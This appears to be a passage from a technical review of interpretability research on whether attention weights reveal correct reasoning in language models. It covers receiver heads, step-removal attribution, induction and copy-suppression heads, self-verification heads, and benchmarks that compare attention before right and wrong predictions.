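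For the second method, Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's attention weights over all pairs of tokens between two sentences, which produced a smaller map with one row and one column per sentence. They then averaged each column to find how much attention a sentence received from later ones, leaving out pairs fewer than four sentences apart. In most heads the averages were fairly even, but in some a few sentences received noticeably more attention than the rest. They called these receiver heads and identified them by their kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest.

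Receiver heads were reasonably consistent. Heads' kurtosis on one half of the problems had a correlation of 0.67 with their kurtosis on the other half. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to favour the same sentences. The average correlation between pairs of these heads was 0.60, although it was 0.45 even for randomly chosen heads.

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether receiver heads matter by disabling large groups of them and comparing the results with those from disabling other heads in the same layers. The model solved 64.1% of the test problems with all 1,920 heads active.

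| Heads disabled | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Disabling 512 produced a statistically significant gap between the two kinds (p = 0.02), but that is more than a quarter of the model's heads. Receiver heads as a group therefore seem somewhat more important than other heads, but this doesn't show that the sentences they attend to are the important ones.

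The third method, masking, prevents all later tokens from attending to a sentence, in every head and layer, and measures how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. Because the text of the trace stays the same, masking captures mainly direct effects. Resampling also includes indirect effects, since the model can write a different continuation.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
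|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Masking and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Masking and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

The correlation between masking and resampling was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, so the agreement is probably not due to chance. But a correlation of 0.22 means that one ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations with masking substantial because the methods measure different kinds of influence and resampling is noisy. They also acknowledge that a sentence's position affects its receiver-head score, and that masking puts the model in a situation that didn't occur in training.

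The measures agree better when sentences are grouped by type. Receiver heads attended most to sentences that made plans, expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and little to calculations. In resampling, planning and doubt also influenced the answer more than calculation did, but checking sentences scored lower. The results for sentence types were similar in a smaller model based on Llama.

Singh and Hakkani-Tür found a much closer match between attention and importance, but only after training a network on the attention from every head. Attention maps can contain a lot of information about which parts of a trace matter even if no simple average of the weights reveals it.

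### Removing steps from a trace

Later work has mostly measured the influence of reasoning steps by removing them. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduced AttriCoT, which deletes each step in turn and records how the log probability of every later step changes. If the average log probability per token of "Wren is transparent" is −0.1 with the full trace and −2.1 without the rule "Sterpuses are transparent", the rule's importance for that conclusion is 2.0. The basic method needs about one model run per step, far fewer than resampling.

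Wei and colleagues compared several methods of ranking earlier steps by their influence on a later step. They deleted the steps each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the earlier steps, and measured how much the log probability of the later step fell. The table shows the methods' summary scores on school mathematics problems for four models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. A higher score means the method found more influential steps.

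| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Masking as in *Thought Anchors*, better version | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Setting attention weights to 0 in one layer, better version | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |

AttriCoT beat masking in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. But the test favours AttriCoT, because both delete steps and measure log probability. The last row comes from a shortcut that takes little compute. It changes attention in a single layer and uses a small network to estimate the effect on the output. Its low scores suggest that one layer's attention captures only a fraction of a step's influence, though they may be partly due to the approximation.

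Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked for the smallest set of steps from which a model could still reach the correct answer. They removed steps in different orders and undid a removal if the model answered correctly in fewer than four of five attempts or if the remaining text was too improbable. When they ranked steps by gradients, the final set contained 18% to 31% of the steps, depending on the model and dataset. A random order left 22% to 33%, so ranking by gradients helped only modestly. Rankings by another language model, which saw only the text, did worse than a random order, leaving 31% to 43%.

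Nikankin and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the model's internal vectors to predict whether a step was removable. The classifiers were right at least 80% of the time, using only information available before the model wrote any later steps. The language model that judged from the text was right at most 60% of the time. The internal vectors therefore contain information about a step's importance before any later token has attended to that step. The study included only traces with correct answers, so it cannot show whether important steps look different when the reasoning fails.

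### Influential steps can be wrong

Even a perfect measure of influence would not measure correctness. Serrano and Smith explicitly exclude correctness from their definition of a faithful explanation. If a model gives a wrong answer, a faithful explanation identifies whatever led to the mistake.

Bogdan and colleagues' traces contain clear examples of wrong sentences that influenced later reasoning. One problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The correct answer is 90, from 188 fours and 98 eights. The model counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so it got a total of 187. Resampling showed that the sentence with this total made a later check of the fours in the hundreds place less likely by 22 percentage points. The next wrong result, "187 − 98 = 89", made six later sentences of doubt and checking more likely, by 16 to 28 points.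 The trace still ended with an incorrect answer.

A wrong step can also shape reasoning that succeeds. Another problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first answered 20, then converted the number to check and got the correct answer, 19. Masking linked the sentence proposing this check to later sentences about the discrepancy between the two answers and the reason for it.

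The same applies to single words. If a model calls a sterpus "opaque" in the puzzle with two adjectives because a head attends strongly to that word, the large weight is a faithful explanation of the answer, even though the answer is wrong.

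## How do attention heads bring the next correct word into the output?

Some attention heads copy words. When one of them gives most of its attention to "transparent", the model becomes more likely to write "transparent" next. This is the most likely reason attention to the correct next word might accompany correct answers. But other heads make a word less likely when they attend to it, so an attention weight alone doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers the word's probability.

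### Where a head attends and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues divide a head into two parts. The query and key matrices determine how much attention each position receives, while the value and output matrices determine what the head adds to the vector at the reading position. For a single head, the direct effect on the output logit of a word w is:

effect(w) = A[T, 1] × c(1, w) + … + A[T, T] × c(T, w)

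Here c(j, w) is the amount by which w's logit would change if the head gave position j all of its attention. The formula leaves out the rescaling before the final step and what later layers do with the head's output. The attention weights are never negative, but c can be.

In a copying head, c is large and positive when w is the word at position j. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model without feed-forward parts mostly copied. But a head can also write something quite different from the word it attends to. For example, a head that attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep" can help to produce "mind" in "keep in mind" and "bay" in "keep at bay" without attending to either word. Its output depends only on "keep", so it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

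### Induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the opening of the first Harry Potter book. If each word is one token and "Mrs Dursley" has already occurred, the head copies "Dursley" when the text reaches "Mrs" again.

1. At "Dursley", a head in an earlier layer attends to the preceding token and adds information to the vector there, marking that "Mrs" came before it.
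2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches the keys of positions that follow a "Mrs", so "Dursley" gets a large weight.
3. The induction head's value and output matrices raise the logit of "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues identify these heads using a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the logit of that following token. Since the tokens are random, the head can't rely on facts or grammar learned in training.

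The same mechanism can produce mistakes. When induction heads form during training, the model gets worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the passage, because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before. The Wren prompt has a similar problem, since "Wren is a sterpus" occurs twice and "Wren is transparent" only once. An induction head that weighted the three matches equally would give two thirds of its attention to "a", which may be why GPT-2 predicted that word.

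The head in step 1 is essential, but its map shows only that each token attends to the one before it, and its contribution is in the row for "Dursley", not the row that predicts the next word. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat induction heads as an example of how maps can both inform and mislead. The induction head's map shows where the predicted word came from, but not how the head found it.

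GPT-2 may also use another method, in which the earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Attention to an earlier copy of the current word can therefore help predict the next word. This is another reason not to interpret the 13 Gemma heads that attended from "transparent" to "transparent" as evidence about how the model chose that word.

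The causal evidence for induction heads is strongest in small models. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. In small models without feed-forward parts, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this improvement. Ordinary one-layer models cannot form induction heads, which require two heads in sequence, and their predictions hardly improve over a text. When the researchers let each key include part of the previous token's key, the predictions of one-layer models also improved over a text. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational.

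Later work extended the removal experiments to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled the induction heads in three models that had to predict artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied how induction heads form in a simplified two-layer model and found that the training time this takes grows with the square of the text's length.

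Some induction heads match patterns as well as exact words. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one that worked on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. At the colon, this head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions in earlier lines. Another head attended from a translated sentence to the word in the original that should be translated next. Its score for attending to the right token in repeated random text was 0.85, but its score for copying that token was only 0.20. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers have to process its output.

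### Heads that copy a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". GPT-2 gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The circuit they found contains 26 heads, and the table shows its three main steps.

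| Heads | Row in the map | Where most attention goes | What the heads write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | That this name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | "to" | Second "John" | A signal that steers later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | "to" | "Mary" | "Mary" |

The name movers behave as the idea behind Hsiao and Dutta's claim would predict. Their average attention weight on the right name was 0.59, and the correlation between their attention to a name and how much they raised its logit was above 0.81. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

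Name movers copy whichever name they attend to, right or wrong. The S-inhibition heads make the answer correct, though their largest attention weights are on the wrong name. A score that counted attention to "Mary" as good and attention to "John" as bad would penalize these heads for attention that helps produce the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues used this account to make the model fail. They added a sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives something away. This raised the rate at which GPT-2 preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so an extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which may have steered the name movers away from the right answer, but the researchers did not work out the full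 mechanism.

Disabling all the name movers at once reduced the average gap between the two names' logits by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Four of these backup heads had already behaved much like name movers, while others had copied both names or the wrong one. Removing heads that clearly copy the answer can therefore make them seem almost unnecessary.

### Heads that suppress the word they attend to

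Wang and colleagues also found two heads that attend to the right name and lower its logit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined one of these heads, which is in GPT-2's second-to-last layer, on ordinary web text. They illustrate its main function with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" again because that word has just occurred. The head attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

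The head's matrices support this description. For 85% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token makes its logit one of the ten that fall the most. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except suppress words that the model already predicts, and 76.9% of its direct effect on GPT-2's output remained. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of them in the Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism there.

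Copy suppression helps when the predicted repetition is wrong, as with "love", but it works against the right answer in a puzzle whose conclusion repeats a word from the premises. The other suppressing head is in GPT-2's last layer, so it is one of the 12 heads that Hsiao and Dutta examined there.

Such a head could also make a correlational study misleading. The head attends more to "transparent" when earlier layers predict it more strongly. Its attention to the right word might therefore be higher before right answers than before wrong ones, and might even predict correctness on new questions, although the head makes right answers less likely.

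Suppressing heads also complicate removal experiments. If a researcher disables the name movers, the suppressing heads suppress less, which makes up for part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in the name task to this reduced suppression.

### Two heads with the same attention

In the earlier puzzle with two adjectives, Wren is a sterpus and the right answer is "transparent", not "opaque". A copying head and a suppressing head have identical attention rows for the last "is", with 0.60 on "transparent", 0.10 on "opaque" and 0.30 on other words that don't affect either adjective's logit. The copying head would raise an adjective's logit by 5 if all of its attention were on that adjective, and the suppressing head would lower it by 4. Both adjectives start with a logit of 0, and the last column assumes that the model can only choose between them.

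| Active heads | Logit of "transparent" | Logit of "opaque" | Probability of "transparent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Copying head | 0.60 × 5 = 3.0 | 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 | 92% |
| Suppressing head | 0.60 × (−4) = −2.4 | 0.10 × (−4) = −0.4 | 12% |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.1 | 62% |

Suppose the suppressing head's weight on "transparent" rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and its weights on the other words fall correspondingly. With both heads active, the logit of "transparent" falls to 3.0 − 3.2 = −0.2, and its probability falls to 43%. The model now assigns a higher probability to the wrong word, even though the average attention to the right word has increased.

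To tell the two heads apart, a score needs the sign of c, as in the method of Ferrando and colleagues.

### Circuits for step-by-step deduction

*How to think step-by-step* looked for such mechanisms in puzzles from PrOntoQA, the benchmark family that includes the Wren question. One puzzle gives the premises "Tumpuses are bright", "Lempuses are tumpuses" and "Max is a lempus", and asks whether Max is bright. Llama 2 7B answers in five sentences. It restates that Max is a lempus and that lempuses are tumpuses, and infers that Max is a tumpus. It then restates that tumpuses are bright and concludes that Max is bright. The paper divides each sentence into two subtasks, which are to choose what the sentence is about and then to complete it. The model completes three of the sentences by copying a premise and the other two by making an inference.

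The researchers chose heads for each kind of subtask and disabled the rest by replacing their outputs with averages. They selected copying heads only by attention weight on the word to be copied. For the inferences, they used activation patching, which meant restoring one head's output at a time in a damaged model and measuring how far the original prediction returned. The heads chosen by patching performed well on all ten subtasks, and the other selections needed more heads. So attention to the right word was not the best guide to which heads mattered, even for copying.

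The resulting circuits contain hundreds of heads. Depending on the subtask, the researchers could disable 475 to 663 of the model's 1,024 heads while keeping 88% to 100% of its correct predictions. "Max is a tumpus" was among the subtasks most sensitive to further removals. The final "Max is bright" was less sensitive, and the researchers point out that the question had already stated this conclusion, as the Wren question does.

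The heads that write the answer are all in layer 16 or later of the model's 32 layers, and several write it at once. The researchers traced the answer back from these heads to the question, the model's own earlier steps and the worked examples. The earlier steps were an important source for the two inferences. The routes from the worked examples are a problem because the same invented word has a different role there. A head on such a route attends to the correct next word for a reason unrelated to the puzzle.

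Before layer 16, attention moves information between related concepts. A small neural network could predict from the vectors at two words whether the puzzle linked them positively, negatively or not at all, and it was most accurate in layers 10 to 15. The vector at one word in "Lempuses are tumpuses" may therefore already contain information about the other. A later head might then retrieve "tumpus" from a position where the word doesn't appear, and the weight on the correct next word would not reflect that retrieval.

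These results come from one model and one rigid format with six worked examples, and the study did not examine the feed-forward layers. The researchers traced the routes only on questions that the full model answered correctly, so the researchers cannot tell whether the same heads behave differently when the reasoning fails.

### Heads that check a result

Attention can also help a model check what it has written. In a countdown puzzle, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 62 from 11, 5 and 68. *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown*, an informal analysis from March 2025, examined a small model trained on such puzzles. After each attempt, the model writes either "this works" or "not" followed by the target. Just after it writes "62", some heads attend back to the "62" in the prompt. With 29 such heads disabled, the model still found the right combination but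 labelled the result "not 62" and kept searching.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this systematically in a model with 3 billion parameters. After a correct result, 33 of its 576 heads put at least 10% of their attention on the target. In 300 puzzles that the model had previously solved and confirmed, disabling all 33 heads made it reject correct results almost every time. Disabling three of them, all in the same layer, had nearly the same effect. Disabling other small subsets also made the model reject correct results, so the three heads are not the whole circuit.

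These heads attend to "62", but the next word is "this". They activate parts of later feed-forward layers that promote words such as "success". Turning off those parts alone made "this" less likely but did not change the model's choice, so the heads must also act in other ways.

The heads respond to a match with the target and don't check the arithmetic. In one attempt, the model wrote "68 - 11 - 5 = 52 - 5 = 47 (not 62)". It had subtracted 5 twice, but its verdict was still right because neither 52 nor 47 is the target. If a similar slip had produced 62, these heads would presumably have helped the model accept it.

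In a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, the effect was weaker even though Lee and colleagues disabled 351 of its 1,920 heads. The model usually rejected the correct result at first, then wrote something like "Wait" and corrected itself. Lee and colleagues also stress that the task puts the answer in the prompt. Many real problems give a model nothing to match its result against, so it must rely on general knowledge.

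### Results that appear nowhere earlier

Copying can explain the words in the logic puzzles because the question contains all of them. It explains much less of the countdown attempt "68 - 11 + 5 = 57 + 5 = 62". The last number, 62, is the target given in the prompt, so a copying head could supply it without any arithmetic. A large weight on the correct next word might then be a bad sign.

The 57 is different because there is no earlier 57 to copy. If the model splits numbers into digits, a 5 and a 7 may occur somewhere earlier, but attention to them would be a coincidence. Attention has to bring information about 68 and 11 to the position where the model predicts the result, and other parts of the model must turn that information into 57. The relevant attention weights, those on 68 and 11, could be just as large when the model wrongly writes 56.

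## On tasks with known solutions, does attention to the needed tokens go with correct steps?

In some tasks, researchers know in advance which earlier tokens a model needs at each step. To write the last digit of 68 + 11, for example, it needs the 8 and the last 1. Researchers can then measure attention to these tokens even if the answer doesn't appear earlier in the text. Two studies, from 2023 and 2025, did this in detail and found that correct answers tend to go with more attention to the needed information. But the link is uneven, and newer work suggests that many errors happen after a model has retrieved what it needs.

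### Five tasks with a list of needed tokens

Spiegel and colleagues created AttentionSpan, a benchmark of five tasks that simple algorithms can solve. For each problem, a program writes out the solution and records which earlier tokens each output token depends on. This record, called a reference attention mask, has the same layout as an attention map, with a 1 for every needed token and a 0 for the rest.

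| Task | What the model must do | Training inputs | Longer test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| String reversal | Write a string backwards | 1–10 characters | 11–50 characters |
| Long addition | Add two numbers, starting with the last digits | 1–4 digits | 5–10 digits |
| Long multiplication | Multiply two numbers by adding up partial products | 1–3 digits | 4–6 digits |
| Flip-flop | Keep track of two stored bits through commands that write, flip or read them | 10 commands | 11–100 commands |
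| Value assignment | Translate a string with a given table, so that A1 B1 C0 turns "ABC" into "110" | 5 table entries | 10–50 table entries |

They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They made each character its own token because the mask would make little sense if one token held several characters that the algorithm treats separately.

The models did much worse on longer inputs. Llama reversed 96% of short strings correctly but 54% of longer ones, and its accuracy on value assignment fell from 94% to 0.5%. An answer counts as correct only if every character is right, but Llama still got 65% of individual characters right on the longer value assignment problems. The benchmark therefore provides many right and wrong predictions by the same model on the same task, which Hsiao and Dutta's comparison of two models did not.

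### Right and wrong predictions compared

For each output character, Spiegel and colleagues used rollout to trace attention back to the original tokens and calculated the share that went to the needed ones. The table shows the average shares on longer inputs and each model's accuracy on individual characters.

| Task | Model | Share before right predictions | Share before wrong predictions | Characters right |
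|---|---|---|---|---|
| String reversal | Llama 3.2 | 4.55% | 2.36% | 96% |
| String reversal | Qwen2.5 | 3.07% | 2.17% | 76% |
| String reversal | Gemma 3 | 3.97% | 2.30% | 38% |
| Value assignment | Llama 3.2 | 3.33% | 1.26% | 65% |
| Value assignment | Qwen2.5 | 1.27% | 1.20% | 81% |
| Value assignment | Gemma 3 | 5.04% | 4.91% | 19% |

The share was higher before correct predictions in all six cases. The difference was substantial for string reversal in every model, but only in Llama for value assignment. Spiegel and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant, but the two smallest only just reach significance if the margins printed with the averages are 95% confidence intervals, and neither does if they are standard errors.

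All the shares are low, probably because rollout gives so much weight to the first tokens in causal models. They also can't be compared between models. In value assignment, Gemma gave the needed tokens a larger share before wrong predictions than Llama or Qwen did before right ones, yet it made by far the most mistakes. Comparing only the models' average attention would therefore suggest that attending to the needed tokens makes a model worse.

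String length may explain part of the differences within each model, because models spread attention more thinly over long strings and may also make more errors on them. Comparing right and wrong predictions at the same length would remove this effect.

Spiegel and colleagues show a link between attention and correctness for only two of the five tasks. Both are essentially copying tasks, in which the model finds a character by its position or looks up an entry in a table. The flip-flop task produced too few errors for a good comparison, but addition produced plenty. Llama got 35% of the output characters wrong on longer numbers. In arithmetic, a model can attend to the right digits and still add them incorrectly, so there is less reason to expect a strong link.

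### Sharp attention on the wrong token

Spiegel and colleagues studied a head that performs the lookup for string reversal. When the model lost its place in a long string, the head's attention stayed sharp but moved to a distant, irrelevant character. A measure of how concentrated attention is would not detect this error, but the share of attention on the needed token would.

The suspected cause is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. A head learns to use the distances that occur in training, and longer strings contain distances that were absent from training.

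Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, also found errors on strings of lengths seen in training. They trained a two-layer model with RoPE to copy strings of up to 100 zeros and ones. On a 100-digit string that the model copied incorrectly, the head in the last layer attended to the right positions but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby. Wen and colleagues think the model finds its place partly by matching the last few characters, which fails when the same sequence occurs more than once. If so, a large weight on the needed token does not guarantee a correct copy, because similar tokens also receive weight.

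Large models also have trouble with repetitive strings. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all miscopied many of the test strings, and their accuracy on longer ones was often well below 50%.

Wen and colleagues also tested a remedy. They gave each token a row and a column number, so that the character to copy is always directly above its copy. A one-layer model with this change copied strings more than 1,000 times longer than those it was trained on. This supports the view that position encoding causes much of the misdirected attention.

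### Raising attention to the needed tokens

Spiegel and colleagues tested whether misdirected attention causes errors by increasing the attention to the needed tokens. They selected the 10% of heads that gave these tokens the most attention on short inputs. On longer inputs, they added a constant, typically between 0.3 and 2, to these heads' weights on the needed tokens. Accuracy rose by up to 90 percentage points.

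They added the constant after the softmax, so the weights in a row no longer sum to 1. Suppose a head gives 0.05 of its attention to the right character and 0.95 to a wrong one. Adding 1 to the weight on the right character raises it to 1.05 and leaves the other at 0.95. The head still copies the wrong character as strongly as before, but it now copies the right one slightly more strongly than the wrong one.

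The improvement shows that the rest of the model can still produce the right output on long strings if some heads supply the right character. However, in string reversal the needed token is the answer, so the intervention directs copying heads to the correct character, which might improve accuracy whatever caused the original errors. The 90-point improvement is also a best case, since Spiegel and colleagues tuned the number of heads and the constant to maximize it.

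The same method did not work for value assignment, where the expected attention pattern was often spread over several heads. Spiegel and colleagues therefore increased only the attention weights that already exceeded a tunable threshold. This improved accuracy, though sometimes by less than on the simpler task.

Selecting heads by the tokens they attend to can also pick out harmful ones. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes a search in Pythia 1B, a small language model, for heads that attend to the city a prompt has linked to a name. The top five heads gave about 0.30 to 0.40 of their attention to the right city, but also 0.20 to 0.34 to a wrong one, and they hurt the model's performance on the task. Strengthening such heads' attention to the right token might still help, but a head's attention to a needed token doesn't show that it normally contributes to the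 right answer.

### Recovering a reasoning tree from attention

In 2023, Hou and colleagues asked whether attention maps reveal the structure of a whole solution. They represented each solution as a tree, with the useful statements at the bottom and later steps above them. In their simplest task, GPT-2 had to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. The k smallest numbers form the bottom of the tree, and the answer is at the top.

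Hou and colleagues' method, MechanisticProbe, has two parts. One predicts from attention which statements are useful, and the other predicts each useful statement's height in the tree. Both use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the label of the most similar known cases. The researchers chose this simple classifier so that good predictions would reflect information in the attention weights rather than the classifier's own ability to learn the task.

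Even attention from an untrained model allows some correct predictions, so they corrected for this:

probe score = (F1 − F1 with a random model) / (1 − F1 with a random model)

A probe score of 0 means attention is no more informative than in a model with random parameters, and a score of 1 means perfect predictions. For the second-smallest number, the F1 score for finding useful numbers was 0.968 with the fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0.486 with the random model, so the probe score is (0.968 − 0.486) / (1 − 0.486) = 0.94.

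Hou and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on ProofWriter, a collection of logic problems, and on science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). All these results are for problems with single-step trees. In the table, the selection score is about which statements are useful, and the ordering score is about their place in the tree.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Selection score | Ordering score |
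|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, second-smallest number | 0% | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| The same after fine-tuning | 99% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| LLaMA, ProofWriter with 4 statements | 95% | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA, ProofWriter with 24 statements | 86% | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| The same after fine-tuning | 100% | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA, ARC | 56% | 0.97 | 0.62 |

The two GPT-2 rows compare the same model before and after it learned a task, a comparison Hsiao and Dutta did not make. Fine-tuning greatly raised both accuracy and the scores. In the fine-tuned model, the lower layers attended to the k smallest numbers and the upper layers to the k-th smallest, which is the correct next word. This is clearer evidence than Gemma's maps that successful models attend to the word they should write. However, Hou and colleagues averaged the maps over the test questions, almost all of which the model answered correctly, so the maps don't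 show what happens before an error.

The LLaMA results show that a model's selection score can be very different from its accuracy. After fine-tuning, the model answered every ProofWriter question correctly, even though it was hard to tell from its attention which of the 24 statements were useful. On ARC, the useful statements could be identified almost perfectly from attention, yet the model got 44% of the questions wrong. Averaging over heads may explain the low selection score on ProofWriter, because it can hide a few heads that attended to the right statements. It can't explain the errors on ARC, where the selection score was high.

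A harder version of the number task shows a similar gap. With 64 numbers and k rising from 1 to 32, GPT-2's accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 15%. The selection score stayed above 0.3, but the ordering score dropped to 0 at around k = 20. The model could still roughly find the k smallest numbers but could no longer pick which of them to write.

### Correlations over batches of questions

Hou and colleagues also checked whether the scores rise and fall with accuracy. A probe score summarizes many classifications, so calculating one requires a group of questions. They drew a random batch of 64 to 128 ProofWriter questions, computed LLaMA's accuracy and both scores on it, and repeated this 2,048 times. Accuracy correlated at 0.27 with the selection score and 0.71 with the ordering score. The two scores were almost uncorrelated with each other.

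A correlation of 0.71 means that the ordering score accounts for about half of the variation in accuracy between batches. It doesn't measure how reliably attention scores could be used to detect a wrong answer to a single question, and Hou and colleagues did not calculate an AUROC. The 2,048 batches are also not independent. If they came from the 1,024 questions used for the main ProofWriter results, each question appeared in about 190 batches.

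Difficulty could also produce much of the correlation. LLaMA's accuracy and ordering score both fell as the number of statements increased, so a batch with many short problems would tend to do well on both. Ruling this out would require calculating the correlation among problems with the same number of statements.

Batches with high ordering scores were also more robust. Hou and colleagues negated one irrelevant statement in each question, which should not change the answer. Accuracy fell by around 10% in batches with an ordering score below 0.7, but rose by around 4% in those with high scores. Difficulty might explain this pattern too.

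### Removing heads that respond to size

Attention maps could contain information that the model doesn't use. To test this, Hou and colleagues removed heads from the fine-tuned GPT-2. They ordered the heads by how strongly each focused on numbers of a particular rank, such as the smallest, and separately by how strongly each focused on particular positions in the list.

Removing the 10% of attention heads that focused most on rank, about 14 of 144, greatly reduced accuracy, but removing the 40% that focused most on position made little difference. The model could still find the smallest number accurately without 90% of the heads in the position ranking.

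The damage therefore depended on which heads were removed. But this was a weak test, because the numbers were in random order and a head that always attends to the fifth number, for example, would contribute little. A tougher test would compare the rank-sensitive heads with others that also respond to the numbers themselves. Removing heads also can't separate the effect of their attention weights from that of their value vectors.

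Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are fairly simple and that averaging hides differences between heads. They tested only one-token answers, so the results don't extend to written reasoning traces. GPT-2 and the original LLaMA are old, and the models in AttentionSpan are newer but small.

### Errors after the right information has arrived

In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, which applies the same two layers repeatedly, to solve linked equations such as x₇ = 20, x₄₂ = 2 and x₇ + x₄₂ = x₂₃. All results are remainders after division by 23. The researchers worked out what each part of the model does and traced individual errors to those parts.

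At the position of x₂₃, first-layer heads attend to the names x₇ and x₄₂. Second-layer heads use these names to fetch the values 20 and 2, and a feed-forward network adds them. The model made 40 errors in about 23,000 test examples.

| Source of the error | Errors |
|---|---|
| First-layer heads did not attend to the right variable | 9 |
| Second-layer heads did not copy the right value | 1 |
| Feed-forward network calculated the wrong result | 30 |

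Altabaa and colleagues counted an attention error when the responsible heads' average weight on a variable was below 0.9. The threshold hardly mattered, because the weight was usually close to 1 and fell almost to 0 in some of the errors. In this model, a low weight on the needed token was a clear warning sign. But three quarters of the errors happened even though the model had attended to the right variables and copied the right values. If a score based on first-layer attention flagged all nine attention errors and ranked the other 31 no better than chance, its AUROC would be (9 × 1 + 31 × 0.5) / 40, or about 0.61.

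Low attention to the needed tokens didn't always indicate a mistake either. When the model kept applying its layers after it had computed a result, the first-layer heads no longer focused on the right variables, but this was no longer necessary because the result was already stored at that position. Spiegel and colleagues similarly say of their own test that a model may spread attention over irrelevant tokens and still follow the right algorithm, provided that those tokens don't change the output much.

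Larger models can also fail after retrieving the right information. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on sums of two numbers that the models had to recall from memory. When their answers were wrong, a decoder could still recover both numbers from the models' internal vectors about as well as when they were right. But the sum was almost entirely missing, so the error was in the addition.

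In other cases, the right answer reaches the final position but the model writes something else. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, used prompts that set KEY1 to "apple" and, after a long stretch of filler, KEY2 to "banana", then asked for KEY1. They studied errors where the models gave another candidate word. In one setting, a simple classifier recovered the correct word from Qwen2.5-3B's last-layer vector in 74% of these errors, compared with about 2% by chance.

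Karim and colleagues took this vector from the position where the model predicts the answer, so attention must have brought information about "apple" there. The attention weights on the needed token may therefore have been high enough in many of these errors. Distance still mattered, because in one setting the model's correct answers rose from 0 to 399 out of 400 when the prompt repeated the right value close to the question.

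Two other studies also found little difference in where models attend. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested five small models that failed to count a word repeated many times but succeeded in a comparison condition. Averaged over layers, attention was spread over the list almost equally in both conditions, but the average could hide changes in single heads.

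*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that refine a whole text over several rounds, using puzzles whose answers follow from a known chain of facts. It measured each fact's influence on the output instead of attention. When an answer was wrong, most of the influence still came from the chain of facts the model cited, not from distractors.

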